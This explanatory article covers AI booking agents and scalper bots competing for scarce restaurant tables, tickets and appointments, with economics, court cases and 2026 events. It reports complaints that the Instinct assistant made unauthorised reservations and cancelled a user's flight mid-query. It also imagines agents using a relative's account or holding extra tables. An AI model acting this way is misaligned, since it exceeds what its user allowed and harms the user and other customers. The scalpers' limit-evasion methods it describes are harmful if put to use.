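# AI Shopping and Booking Agents in Competition for Scarce Slots

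## What does it mean to compete for a scarce slot?

AI shopping and booking agents are programs that search, book and buy on a person's behalf. Most of what they buy is plentiful, but some things, such as concert seats, Saturday-night restaurant tables, clinic appointments and limited-edition sneakers, exist only in fixed quantities. When these run out, an agent that got one for its user has usually kept someone else from getting it.

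Suppose a restaurant puts 100 tables on a booking website at noon and gives them to whoever completes a booking first. A thousand people want one. Most are trying to book on their phones, while some have told an AI agent which evenings suit them and left it to book. A minute or two later, the tables are gone and 900 people have missed out.

Each of those tables is a *slot*, one unit of something in fixed supply that only one buyer can have. The noon release is a *drop*, in which a fixed stock of slots goes on sale at an announced time. A diner who has chosen a table but not yet confirmed it may have a *hold*, which takes the slot off sale while the buyer decides or pays. A held slot looks taken to everyone else, but it may become available again. A *rival* is a person who wants the same slot as the user and can't have it if the user's agent gets it.

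Real drops look much like this. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, described trying to book a table at Julius' Castle in San Francisco when the booking platform OpenTable released a month of reservations at noon on a Monday in November. Every attempt ended in an error or a notice that the table was no longer available, and all the reservations were gone within about 90 seconds. Barmann found it hard to believe that people had made all the bookings by hand. But the only evidence for this is the speed, and a crowd of people booking at the same moment could also fill one restaurant's calendar very quickly.

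### Why slots run out

A fixed supply of slots creates competition only when more people want slots than there are slots available. A restaurant with 100 tables and 80 would-be diners turns nobody away. Whether slots are scarce depends on their price, and in the noon drop that price is zero.

Suppose the thousand people place different values on a booking, beyond the cost of the meal, spread evenly from almost nothing to $100. If the restaurant charged a booking fee of $90, only the 100 people who value a booking most would still want a table, and there would be one for each of them. That fee is the market-clearing price. GAO's *Event Ticket Sales* (2018), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, defines it for tickets as the price at which the number on sale equals the number customers are willing to buy. At a lower fee, some people willing to pay it would not get a table.

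Sellers often know this and charge less anyway. Event organisers and other industry sources told GAO that performers do so because they do not want fans to see them as gouging and want people on ordinary incomes to be able to attend. Some prefer to have the most enthusiastic fans in the front rows rather than the richest. A sold-out show is good for everyone's reputation, and a bigger crowd buys more merchandise. Organisers also underprice by accident when they misjudge demand. But according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), sellers often set prices to maximise revenue and deliberately charge less only for some events.

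Restaurants have a further reason not to raise prices. In *A Note on Restaurant Pricing*, the economist Gary Becker (1991) tried to explain why a popular restaurant with a permanent surplus of customers doesn't charge more. He assumed that each customer's demand rises with other customers' demand, which makes the crowd part of the attraction. A restaurant that raised its prices until the crowd disappeared might then lose the people who came because of it. Vikas Khanna, whose New York restaurant Bungalow is very hard to book, said in Columbia News Service's *New York Banned Reservation Resales* (2025) that "we keep our menu prices reasonable for a reason." Bhave and Budish (2017) call the underpricing of event tickets a long-standing puzzle, because it costs the seller revenue and encourages brokers to spend effort capturing the difference between the ticket price and what buyers would pay.

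Resale prices give a rough idea of how large that difference can be. Bloomberg's *Restaurant Owners Are Fed Up With Reservation-Hoarding Bots* (2023) found people offering up to $125 on Appointment Trader, a resale site, for a table at the New York restaurant Don Angie. Reservations at another restaurant, Bungalow, sold there for as much as $291, and Bloomberg's *NY Black Market for Hot Restaurant Bookings Shut Down by Law* (2024) reported prices of up to $1,000, not including the meal. GAO found tickets to one sold-out rock concert, originally about $50 to $100, listed for resale at about $90 to $790. The usual gap is smaller, because these figures are for the most popular places and events, and some are listing prices that buyers may not have paid. One study that GAO reviewed, covering 56 concerts, found that about a quarter of resold tickets went for less than face value.

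### What decides instead of price

When more people will pay the price than there are slots, another rule has to decide who gets one. The most common rule online is *first come, first served*, which favors the fastest buyers. *Increasing Ticketing Allocative Efficiency Using Marginal Price Auction Theory* (2023) describes how tickets are usually sold. The seller announces a time for the sale, and the website records when each user arrives and serves users in that order until the tickets are gone.

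Waiting in line is an older version of the same rule. Six friends joined the line at 4 a.m., twelve hours early, for a free campaign speech by Barack Obama in Madison in 2012, according to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin. Other sellers allocate slots by chance, as even the most popular Broadway shows typically do for a small number of cheap seats. Hospital emergency departments prioritise patients by need. Connections and memberships also matter a good deal, sometimes before the public sale begins. New York's attorney general found, according to GAO, that an average of 38 per cent of tickets to the state's highest-grossing concerts went to presales open only to groups such as fan clubs and holders of certain credit cards. In a sample of such concerts, organisers held back about another 16 per cent for venues, guests and other insiders.

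An AI agent's usefulness depends heavily on which of these rules applies. In a race, it has an obvious advantage over a person with a phone because it can wait in an online queue all night without getting tired. In a random draw with one entry per person, it can do little more than make sure the person is entered, and at a hospital it should make no difference.

### Bots and personal agents

Automated buying is much older than AI agents. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report *"That's the Ticket" Workshop* (2020) described bots as programs that mimic human interactions on computers, sometimes at greatly accelerated speeds. That description would cover almost any booking software, so *bot* here means a program written to buy or book automatically, usually at scale and often for resale. The typical owner is a scalper, who wants to profit from the gap between the posted price and the market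 price. FTC staff wrote that brokers see this gap as "free money".

A *personal agent* is an AI system that searches, books or buys for one user on that user's instructions. Google offers something similar in its search engine. *Booking restaurants in South Africa has just got easier* (Madikane, 2026) presents it as a way to go from planning a dinner to booking it in a few steps. Meta has launched a personal agent called Muse in Britain, where restaurants are reporting trouble with automated requests, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026).

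The clear cases are easy to tell apart. A scalper's bot takes 40 tables that its owner never means to sit at, and 40 parties must then pay the scalper or eat elsewhere. A personal agent takes one table, and its user comes to dinner. The difference lies in the number of slots and in what happens to them afterwards. The software may be much the same, and several real cases fall in between:

- **One diner, a bot's workload.** In August 2026 Resy banned an entrepreneur whose AI agent had been looking for a table at the New York restaurant 4 Charles Prime Rib "hundreds of times every hour of the day", as Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, reported. The search was on behalf of one person, but the traffic looked like a scalper's.
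- **A commercial scanner for ordinary diners.** Fortune (2014) covered two services, Hot Tables and Table Sweep, that competed to tell people about newly vacant tables. Hot Tables scanned OpenTable for them. The scanning was automatic and on a large scale, and the diners wanted to eat.
- **Resale with an AI front end.** After New York banned unauthorised reservation sales, Appointment Trader's founder planned to return with an "AI-concierge". As Columbia News Service explains, a customer would describe the table they wanted to a chatbot, and the site would connect them with another user who could supply it. The customer would seem to have a helpful agent while still buying from a reseller.

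A fourth case can arise without an unusual company, when a user who has not decided on an evening asks an agent to book three and later cancels two. All three bookings are for personal use, but two of them keep other people out for some days. Restaurants may already be seeing something like this. Barmann reports that Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of New York's Golden Steer, says AI bookings are the most likely to be canceled and the most prone to errors, such as a table for five when two people are coming. This is one owner's impression, and it does not distinguish cancellations caused by indecision from those caused by mistakes.

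### Is the contest zero-sum?

Game theorists call a contest *constant-sum* when the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, and *zero-sum* when that total is zero. The noon drop is constant-sum if we count tables, because there are 100 whatever anyone does, and each extra table for the user leaves one fewer for everyone else.

If a thousand people compete for 100 tables by hand and are equally quick, each has a 10 per cent chance. If 50 of them use agents, and an agent always beats a person tapping by hand, those 50 are certain to get a table. The other 950 compete for the remaining 50 tables, so each has a chance of about 5 per cent. If 100 people use agents, nobody tapping by hand gets a table. If all thousand use equally fast agents, everyone is back at 10 per cent, and worse off by whatever the agents cost them.

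The one exception is a slot that would otherwise go unused. Fortune noted that cancelled tables often came back on OpenTable when diners who had missed out assumed that everything was taken. If no one else would have found such a table, an agent that books it isn't competing with anyone.

A table is worth more to some people than to others, so the total value diners get depends on who gets the tables, and the contest is not constant-sum in value. *Marketplace Operators Can Induce Competitive Pricing* (2025) distinguishes three orders in which customers might arrive: the most eager first, the least eager first, or an order unrelated to eagerness. In the example above, with values spread evenly up to $100, the restaurant serves the same number of dinners in each case, but the most eager 100 people would get about $9,500 of value from the tables, a random 100 about $5,000, and the least eager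 100 about $500.

Agents could raise or lower this total. People who make the effort to instruct an agent may care more than average about the table. But asking through an agent takes almost no effort, which brings in people who would never have set an alarm for noon. Jackson notes that heavy searching probably requires a premium AI subscription, so the winners may be those with money to spare rather than those who care most.

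The total also falls when a slot goes unused, as happens when a reseller cannot find a buyer for a restaurant table. Resy's data for October 2023 to April 2024, which Columbia News Service cites, show that presumed bots and brokers failed to turn up four times as often as Resy's users in general, and cancelled late twice as often. The exact ratios may be unreliable, because Resy decided which bookings to presume came from bots and publicly supported the law against resale.

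Competing for a slot also wastes effort. In *Restaurant Puzzles*, Friedman imagines diners who wait 45 minutes for a table and dislike the wait as much as paying $10 more. The restaurant would receive the extra $10, but nobody benefits from the wait, which doesn't let the restaurant serve more people. A race between agents can waste resources in the same way.

People disagree about whether resale adds or destroys value. A commentary at Econlib argues that third-party reservation sellers probably improve total welfare. They could do so as in the example above, where a resale moves a table from someone who values it at $20 to someone who values it at $90. The New York State Restaurant Association objects that "only people who can afford to pay are getting the reservation." The disagreement is partly about what should count as value. Willingness to pay depends on income as well as desire, so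 a rich person acting on a whim can outbid a poorer couple celebrating an anniversary. With a clinic appointment, the gap between what people would pay and what they need can be much wider.

Who receives the value also matters. At a $90 fee, the tables in the example create about $9,500 of value, of which the restaurant collects $9,000 and the diners keep $500. Free tables handed out at random create only $5,000, but the diners keep all of it. A restaurant that charges nothing is in effect giving the value of its tables to its customers, who compete for it at noon.

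### How hard may an agent try?

This problem hardly comes up in ordinary shopping. When an agent buys a kettle from a warehouse with thousands in stock, the next customer can still buy one at the same price, and the factory can make more. An agent that searches 50 shops for a discount serves its user better, mainly at the expense of a seller who agreed to the price.

When an agent improves its user's chances of getting a scarce slot, it reduces the chances of other people, who are not part of the conversation. If a restaurant releases its tables at noon, for example, the agent could have the user's details ready and make one request at that moment. It could check for cancellations every ten minutes, or every second. It could open a second account in the name of the user's sister, or hold four tables while the user decides. Users send an agent because they want the table, so trying to win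 is part of its job, but that leaves open how hard it may try and by what means.

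## How did bots come to compete for tickets, sneakers and tables?

Resellers have used software to buy concert tickets since at least 2002, long before anyone could ask an AI agent to do it. They later used similar software to buy sneakers and game consoles, and to book restaurant tables and driving tests. Resellers have already tried much of what a personal agent could do to win a slot.

### Where a bot has the advantage

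A person buying a ticket has to load the page, choose seats, show that they are human and enter payment details. A bot can have all of that ready before the sale opens. Ticket sites tried to slow bots with CAPTCHAs, short puzzles that people can solve and software supposedly can't. CBS News reported in 2010 that a person needed 5 to 10 seconds to answer one, while bots belonging to Wiseguy Tickets needed "a fraction of a second". When the good seats sell out within a minute, a lead of several seconds is often enough to get them.

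Bots also make it easy to buy under many identities. Most sellers limit how many slots each customer can have, but they can only count accounts, names, payment cards and internet addresses. A reseller who wants 1,000 tickets to a show with a limit of four needs 250 identities, real or invented. Extra identities help even in a random draw, where speed gives no advantage. Suppose the restaurant with 100 tables draws names at random from a thousand people, and a reseller adds 500 false names. The reseller can expect to win about 33 tables, and everyone else's chance falls from 10 per cent to under 7.

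Holds give bots a further advantage. On a ticket site a hold usually lasts only a few minutes, but a bot can open hundreds at once, keep the best seats and let the rest go. Meanwhile, other customers see a sold-out show, and some give up. With restaurant tables a hold can last for weeks, because diners can often book for free and cancel later. A reseller can take a table, advertise it, and give it back if nobody pays.

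### Tickets

Wiseguy combined speed with false identities. The Justice Department's *Four Indicted in $25 Million Scheme Defrauding and Hacking Ticketmaster* (2010) announced charges against four people connected with the company. According to the indictment, quoted in The Register (2010), they made more than $25 million by buying and reselling over 1.5 million tickets, or about $17 a ticket. They signed up for thousands of throwaway email addresses and registered hundreds of fake companies. For one Bruce Springsteen concert in July 2008 they got 440 tickets. The scheme ran from 2002 to 2009, and two of the men pleaded guilty to hacking and wire fraud charges in November 2010.

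The United States had no federal law against ticket bots at the time, so prosecutors relied on laws about hacking and fraud. Lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked the judge to dismiss the case. They argued that the government's theory would let any website enforce its terms of service with criminal penalties, and use them against competitors. Wiseguy had paid for its tickets, but its bots had defeated measures that the ticket sites built to keep them out, which goes further than ignoring the terms. No jury had to decide between these views because the defendants pleaded guilty.

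The best evidence about the following years comes from New York, where Eric Schneiderman, then the state's attorney general, spent more than three years investigating ticket sales. He published the results in January 2016 as *Obstructed View*, and later told the US Senate that his investigators had subpoenaed documents and data and taken testimony. They found that one broker had bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden within a minute of the tickets going on sale, according to the ABA Journal's *New York AG says ticket sales for concerts, sporting events*. The limit was four per customer, so the broker must have placed the equivalent of 253 full orders, about four every second. That day the broker and others bought 15,000 tickets to U2's North American shows.

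No one person could have made the U2 purchase by hand, though a large team might have. Investigators thought the buyer likely used a bot, according to Consumerist's *New York Attorney General Calls For Caps On Ticket Resale Prices* (2016). The state later named the buyer as Prestige Entertainment, which paid $3.35 million to settle. Prestige had also bought internet addresses from a proxy service so that ticket sites would not notice its bots, according to the Madison County Courier.

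The investigators found that industry insiders, as well as bots, helped make ticketing what they called "a fixed game" (quoted in WGBH, 2016). Presales and insiders left an average of only about 46 per cent of tickets for the general public, according to Fortune's *What New York’s Attorney General Thinks About Ticket Bots* (2016). In an arena with 15,000 seats, that comes to 6,900 tickets, and a broker who took 1,012 of them would have about 15 per cent of the public sale. The 8,100 seats that never reached the public sale would have reduced a fan's chances much more than the broker did, although a fan who missed out could reasonably blame the broker too.

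Settlements did not end the use of ticket bots. In April 2016 six ticket sellers, including Just In Time Tickets, agreed to pay New York $2.7 million and stop using bots, as Morris (2016) reported. Congress banned the practice nationally later that year with the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act. When the Justice Department announced the first cases under the Act in January 2021, Just In Time Tickets was again among the defendants, with a penalty of $11.2 million.

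More recent federal cases have relied less on speed and more on the number of accounts. The FTC sued the Maryland broker Key Investment Group in August 2025 and brought a case against another broker, Elite Events, in July 2026, according to the agency. The largest case so far began on October 15, 2026, when the government sued REPS & Company, a San Diego broker, and three of its executives. The Justice Department accuses REPS of buying 18.5 million tickets to at least 83,000 events for more than $1.3 billion and making nearly $121 million from resale, according to *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes* (Alston, 2026).

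The government gives figures for individual concerts in all three cases:

| Broker and concert | Accounts | Tickets | Tickets per account | Limit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key Investment Group, Taylor Swift | 49 | 273 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Elite Events, Metallica | 75 | 277 | 3.7 | 6 |
| REPS, Beyoncé in Kansas City | about 1,300 | 7,624 | 5.9 | 4 to 8 |

The average account stayed within or close to the limit, so the ticket sites had apparently enforced their limits on each account but not on each buyer.

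REPS also seems to have depended heavily on people. Stereogum's *DOJ Sues Scalper For Illegally Buying 18.5M Tickets* (2026) reports that the government's complaint alleges the company hired ticket buyers in the Philippines and disguised their internet addresses. Giacomazzo (2026), in *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*, adds that staff had virtual credit cards and a troubleshooting guide called the "Error Bible", which helped them get around Ticketmaster's restrictions. Press reports often call this a bot scheme, and Alston lists bots among the alleged methods, but most of the methods on this list would also work for people buying tickets by hand. Key Investment Group says it uses no bots and that buying through several accounts is normal among resellers.

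REPS allegedly made $833,323 on the Beyoncé concert, or about $109 a ticket. For a Pitbull concert near Syracuse, New York, it allegedly used 700 accounts to buy 5,430 tickets and made about $22 on each. The allegations have not been tested at trial, and WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026) reported two days after the filing that REPS had not responded publicly.

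### Sneakers, consoles and trading cards

Sneaker companies created a similar opportunity on purpose. Nike and Adidas release some models in small numbers, at prices far below what collectors will pay. Fans used to line up outside shops overnight, which sometimes led to fights and brought out the police. In 2012 Nike began letting customers reserve a pair by sending a shop a message on Twitter, and programmers soon wrote software that spotted the shop's announcement and replied before people could.

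A small industry grew from this. Developers sold sneaker bots to the public, often in limited numbers, and buyers resold copies of the most successful ones for thousands of dollars. Many buyers also joined "cook groups", private chats that charge a monthly fee for release dates, links and advice on using the software. The bots and groups let people who couldn't code compete like professional resellers.

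The brands responded by moving many releases from first-come, first-served sales to random draws in their own apps, and by cancelling orders that looked automated. Nike changed its terms of sale in 2022 to say that it could cancel orders placed with bots. Draws removed the advantage of speed, so bot users put more effort into running many accounts.

In 2020 the pandemic and a computer chip shortage made other goods scarce, and the sneaker groups began buying those too. Nvidia apologised that September after its new graphics card, the RTX 3080, sold out almost immediately, and said bots had been part of the traffic. When Sony's PlayStation 5 came out in November, CrepChiefNotify, a British group that had started with sneakers, said its members had bought almost 3,500 consoles. Walmart said it had blocked more than 20 million bot attempts in the first half hour of one PlayStation sale.

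Neither number shows how many consoles ended up with resellers, and both should be treated with some caution. CrepChiefNotify was selling memberships, so a large haul was good advertising. Walmart was reassuring angry customers, and the 20 million blocked attempts could have come from a few thousand programs retrying repeatedly.

Resellers also sought out trading cards as collectors drove up the prices of Pokémon and sports cards, but buyers often clashed in person. In May 2021 the American retailer Target temporarily stopped selling these cards in its shops after a fight over cards outside a Wisconsin shop. Resellers can clear a shelf without software, but bots let them buy up stock from many online shops at the same time.

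### Tables and appointments

Restaurant bots are at least as old as the sneaker industry's cook groups. In 2013 Diogo Mónica, a software engineer in San Francisco, wrote a program to watch for tables at State Bird Provisions, a popular restaurant that released them online at 4 a.m. He noticed that they were all gone by 4:01 and concluded that other people's bots were taking them. He then wrote his own bot and published the code so that other diners could use it. This may have been fair to people who read his blog, but diners who had never heard of it had to compete with more bots.

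The following year a San Francisco website called ReservationHop began booking tables under invented names and selling the reservations for a few dollars each. Restaurant owners were furious, partly because an unsold booking could leave them with an empty table. Jonas Frey started Appointment Trader in 2021 after struggling to get an appointment at a motor vehicle office in Nevada. Unlike ReservationHop, it is a marketplace where other people sell the bookings they hold. Frey can therefore say that the site doesn't take any tables itself, but many of its sellers book tables in order to resell them there.

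Some of these sellers use bots, but others work by hand. A student at Brown University told the *New Yorker* in 2024 that he had made about $70,000 in a year by reselling restaurant reservations. A seller like this needs very little money compared with a ticket broker. REPS allegedly spent an average of about $70 per ticket and would have lost that money on any it couldn't sell. A table usually costs nothing to book, and the restaurant bears most of the loss if the reservation goes unsold.

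Resellers have also moved into public services, where the usual defence of resale is much weaker. A learner driver in Britain pays £62 for a weekday driving test, but long waiting lists have let resellers charge up to £500 for an earlier date. The government announced in November 2025 that it would let only learners themselves book tests. Spanish police arrested 69 people in 2023 over a scheme that used a bot to book free immigration appointments and sold them for €30 to €200. In March 2025 the US embassy in India cancelled about 2,000 visa appointments that it said bots had made.

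Scalpers in Chinese hospitals were selling places in the queue well before any of this, mostly by paying people to stand in line. In a video that spread widely in 2016, a woman in a Beijing hospital shouted at scalpers and said they wanted 4,500 yuan for a 300-yuan appointment. A fan who misses a concert can see another one, but a patient who can't pay may have to wait while an illness gets worse. Governments keep appointment prices low so that people on ordinary incomes can see a doctor, and resale defeats that purpose.

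### The autumn of 2026

Hypebot's *The Bots Are Winning. Now Concerts Are Getting Canceled* (2026) describes three well-known musicians who had trouble with ticket sales in October 2026 and blamed bots. One of them, the country singer Garth Brooks, had added a matinee in Kansas City because two earlier shows left many fans without tickets. When it went on sale on October 23 through AXS, a ticketing company, more than 90,000 users joined the online queue. Brooks's team said most of them were bots. Automated traffic reportedly put holds on seats across the floor and lower level, so real customers couldn't get them. AXS and the venue stopped the sale, and Brooks cancelled the concert.

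This is an unusual outcome for a ticket bot. A reseller makes money only if the show goes ahead, so whoever ran these bots probably gained nothing. If many resellers were each holding seats to get the best ones, they may together have ruined the sale for themselves as well as the fans.

Five days later the English singer Sam Fender postponed a presale for two stadium shows in Newcastle. The ticket seller, Gigantic, said it had found an "unusually high volume of suspicious activity" and had blocked malicious traffic (Catlin, 2026, *'Sophisticated Bot Attack' Derails Hometown Concert Presale for Major British Rock Star*). The sale took place the next morning. Fender had recently objected in public to the prices for this tour and had them lowered. The lower prices helped fans who got tickets, but they also left more profit for anyone who could resell one.

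When the singer RAYE opened advance registration for a presale for her concert at the Royal Albert Hall in London, it drew 1.8 million registrations for about 5,000 places. RAYE said that scalpers had flooded it using AI bots. Registering early gave no obvious advantage, so the bots would have been used to add false names.

How much the bots mattered depends on how many real people were behind these totals. If 90 per cent of RAYE's registrations were false, 180,000 were still real, or 36 for every place, and nearly all of those fans would have missed out even without bots. The Kansas City arena holds a little under 20,000 people. If 80 per cent of Brooks's queue was bots, nearly all of the remaining 18,000 users could have had a seat, assuming each wanted only one, so the bots would have created the shortage. But if 40 per cent were bots, 54,000 people were waiting, and most of them would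 have missed out even without bots.

### Who counted the bots?

Nobody outside the companies involved has checked these shares. A ticketing company whose website fails during a sale has a reason to blame bots, because that makes the company a victim. The best-known example is the 2022 sale for Taylor Swift's Eras tour. Billions of requests from fans, bots and resellers overwhelmed Ticketmaster's site, and the company cancelled the general sale, according to Claims Journal (2025). Joe Berchtold, the president of its parent company, Live Nation, told a Senate hearing in January 2023 that it had faced "three times the amount of bot traffic than we had ever experienced", WSOC-TV reported. This may well be true, but the senators could not count the traffic themselves.

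Ticketmaster may also have had reasons not to stop resellers. The FTC accuses it in a lawsuit of letting brokers exceed its ticket limits and then earning fees on the resale, and a judge allowed the case to go ahead in September 2026 (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). The FTC says the company decided against an outside identity check in 2021 because it was "too effective", according to Audacy's *FTC sues Ticketmaster/Live Nation in L.A. over scalpers*.

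Even an accurate count of bot traffic doesn't show how many tickets bots bought. A bot that reloads a page every second for an hour makes 3,600 requests and may buy nothing, while a lucky fan might make 20 requests and get four tickets. Bots could therefore produce almost all of the traffic in a sale and get few of the tickets. Conversely, if REPS's workers in the Philippines were buying by hand, a count of automated requests would not have included them, even though REPS allegedly got 7,624 tickets in the Beyoncé sale.

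Records of completed purchases are much better evidence. Consumerist reported that New York's investigators, who could subpoena such records, found a dozen brokers who had each bought more than $3 million of tickets between 2013 and 2015. Two of them passed $10 million, using nearly 250 credit cards between them. The federal complaints also give exact numbers of accounts and tickets. In unresolved cases these numbers are still allegations, but defendants can challenge them in court, so the government has good reason to get them right.

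Purchase records show who bought too many tickets more reliably than they show how those people bought them. The records also come mostly from brokers large enough to attract an investigation, so they are a poor guide to how many tickets resellers buy for an ordinary concert. The evidence for restaurants is weaker still, because apart from Resy's own figures it consists mostly of conclusions like Mónica's, based on how quickly tables were booked.

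## What changed when ordinary customers began sending AI agents?

Diogo Mónica had to write a program to watch for open tables at State Bird Provisions. In 2026, someone who has never programmed can type "a table for two there, any Friday in March" into an app and leave an AI agent to find it. The method is old, but far more people can now use it, and most of them are customers the restaurant would be glad to serve.

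### How an agent gets a table

The agent first turns the request into conditions it can check, such as the party size, the dates and the latest acceptable time. A careful agent also asks about important details the user left out, such as whether a cancellation fee is acceptable. Some booking platforms give AI assistants a direct connection that returns a list of available tables. On other sites, the agent opens the booking page in a browser, clicks on a date and fills in the form as a person would. If the restaurant takes bookings by phone, some agents can call it.

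When a suitable table is free, the agent enters the user's details and confirms the booking. Early agents left some of these steps to the user. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, handed back control of the browser when a site asked for a password or payment details. By August 2026, ChatGPT could find and book a table or join a waitlist on the review site Yelp without the user leaving the chat (Komando, *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you*, 2026).

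When the restaurant is full, the agent can wait for a cancellation by *polling*, which means checking the booking page again and again for a newly opened slot. If it checks at regular intervals, it finds a cancelled table after half an interval on average:

| Time between checks | Average delay | Requests per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 24 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 144 |
| 12 seconds | 6 seconds | 7,200 |
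| 1 second | half a second | 86,400 |

A person who checks once an hour has about one chance in 600 of seeing a cancelled table before an agent that checks every 12 seconds. If the agent checks every second instead, it sends the website another 79,200 requests a day and finds the table about five seconds sooner. Those five seconds matter only if someone else's agent is checking nearly as often.

Polling also costs the user little, because the agent doesn't have to read the whole page each time. It can write a short script that loads the page and alerts the agent when a table becomes available.

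In a drop, an agent's advantage is less certain. An agent that reads each page and decides where to click may take several seconds per step, so a practised person could finish first. The same agent might do badly at noon, when a restaurant releases its tables, but very well at 3 a.m., when someone cancels. An agent that uses a script or a direct connection can be much faster than anyone tapping on a phone.

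Phone calls are slower, but they reach restaurants that don't take bookings online. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that called restaurants in a realistic synthetic voice. A year later the *New York Times* reported that people had started about a quarter of the calls. In a test of Meta's Muse agent, contractors placed some of the calls, according to internal posts seen by Reuters and described in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). A restaurant that thinks it is refusing a machine may therefore be refusing a person doing a job similar to a hotel concierge's.

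### Many customers with one agent each

The ticket cases involved a few resellers who each used many accounts. Personal agents may have millions of users, but each user has one account in their own name and intends to use whatever the agent books.

Almost anyone can now use a bot to compete for scarce slots. Sneaker resellers paid heavily for bots and advice, while an agent's user needs only an app and perhaps a subscription. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Americans have downloaded Muse millions of times. Not all of these users will chase scarce tables, but a small number can generate heavy traffic for a popular restaurant. If a thousand people each have an agent that checks the restaurant's page once a minute, the website receives 60,000 requests an hour. Each user accounts for only 60 of them, so there is no obvious person to ban.

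The usual defences against scalpers don't help much against agents sent by ordinary customers. Someone who sends an agent for two seats is within the usual ticket limit and has given a real name. A CAPTCHA may still stop the agent, but it no longer separates resellers from people who want to go to the show. Sellers used to be able to object to resale and automation together, but now they have to decide whether they object to automation by customers who aren't reselling.

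Agents also make mistakes that a scalper's bot would be less likely to make, because agents' instructions are looser. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) collected complaints that Instinct, a new AI assistant, had made reservations users had not authorised, cancelled one user's flight in the middle of a query, and run up a $200 no-show fee at a restaurant. These anecdotes don't show how often Instinct makes mistakes. But when an agent books a scarce table its user never wanted, the user may have to pay a fee and another diner loses the chance to book it.

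### Restaurants in 2026

In the clearest case, Resy banned an entrepreneur in August because his agent searched for tables at 4 Charles Prime Rib "hundreds of times every hour." Jackson took the story from a CNN report of September 23. That rate means a check every few seconds, or perhaps every 15 seconds or so. The agent would nearly always find a cancelled table before a person did, and its requests would stand out in Resy's records.

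Resy also banned bots outright after agents swarmed restaurants on its platform, Faisal reports. Several accounts of the ban mention Muse, which had reached the American public in early autumn, but Muse did not cause all of this traffic. The entrepreneur's case came earlier, and resale bots had troubled Resy for years.

Much of the other evidence from that autumn comes from disappointed diners. Besides the sell-out at Julius' Castle, Barmann described complaints about a one-night pizza event by the New York chef Anthony Mangieri at A16, a San Francisco restaurant. One person had a table for two in checkout, "but within two seconds, everything was gone." Another asked whether any real person had got a slot. Neither could have known whether software had taken the tables, because a crowd of quick diners could again explain the speed.

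In November the complaints spread to Britain. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers the phone himself from 11 every morning. InternetUA's *У Британії ШІ-боти телефонують у ресторани та бронюють столики* (2026) summarises, in Ukrainian, a November 28 *Guardian* report in which Strauss described a caller that had sounded human but slightly wrong. When he asked whether it was a bot, it replied, in Faisal's version, "Yes this is an AI booking process." Strauss argued with it and told it never to call again, but found this unsatisfying because it didn't argue back.

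Headlines connected the call to Muse, which Meta launched in Britain the same week, but the dates make this doubtful. Meta had said in mid-November that Muse would call American businesses for paying subscribers. Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, noted on November 16 that it was not yet officially available in Britain. Muse might still have made the call, but so might another company's agent or one a diner had set up at home. Kowalski (2026), in *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch*, also separated what Meta's plans allow from what nobody had confirmed. The call is good evidence that AI agents are phoning British restaurants, but it doesn't show how many do so or whose they are.

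A few calls could still cause trouble at a restaurant like Strauss's, because a person at a desk can take only one call at a time, unlike a website that can answer thousands of requests at once. If 50 agents redialled from 11 o'clock until they got through, people dialling by hand would mostly hear an engaged tone.

Restaurateurs also complain about cancellations. Amanda Signorelli thinks AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled. She could well be right, because a booking that takes no effort is easy to make before the user has decided to go. To check, a platform would need to compare cancellation rates for bookings made by agents and by people at the same restaurants, for similar dates and party sizes. Otherwise, agents might look unreliable simply because people use them more often at popular restaurants.

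Some diners use AI to argue with restaurants as well as to book. Barmann reports that when restaurants charge a cancellation fee, they may get a reply several pages long that reads like a lawyer's. Ashwin Deshmukh, co-owner of the Manhattan bistro Jean's, described AI-written emails that "pick at our empathy", such as a request to change a table for six because someone is dying. Deshmukh usually can't tell whether the story is true. If it's false, the sender may be taking a table from someone who asked honestly.

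### Sellers that forbid agents

By October 2026, some websites had begun turning personal agents away, according to a report from The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). United Airlines went further than most on November 11, when it added AI agents to the prohibited practices in its contract of carriage, the terms passengers accept when they buy a ticket. *United bans AI agents from buying its tickets, seats and upgrades* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the new Rule 6.J.6 forbids passengers from using an agent "to make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy anything else from United.

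The rule applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves" the agent's actions, so a passenger who chooses a flight and checks the price still breaks it by telling an assistant to buy the ticket. United says it can cancel such a booking without notice. Another clause, Rule 6.K, lets it ban passengers, delete their miles or take legal action when they break its ticketing rules. The examples in that clause are older tricks for getting cheaper fares, but Rijo points out that its general wording would also cover AI agents.

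It is less clear whether an agent may search for flights, but United's rules seem to allow it. The ban covers booking, changing, servicing and buying, and two travel blogs cited by Rijo concluded that an assistant may still show United's flights and prices. Searching is mentioned only in the definition of an AI agent, which is software that acts to "discover, search for, book, purchase" or manage United's products. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers*, thought this broad wording could affect tools that people use to find award seats, the often scarce seats that passengers can book with miles. Even if searching is allowed, United can punish any practice that it considers abusive.

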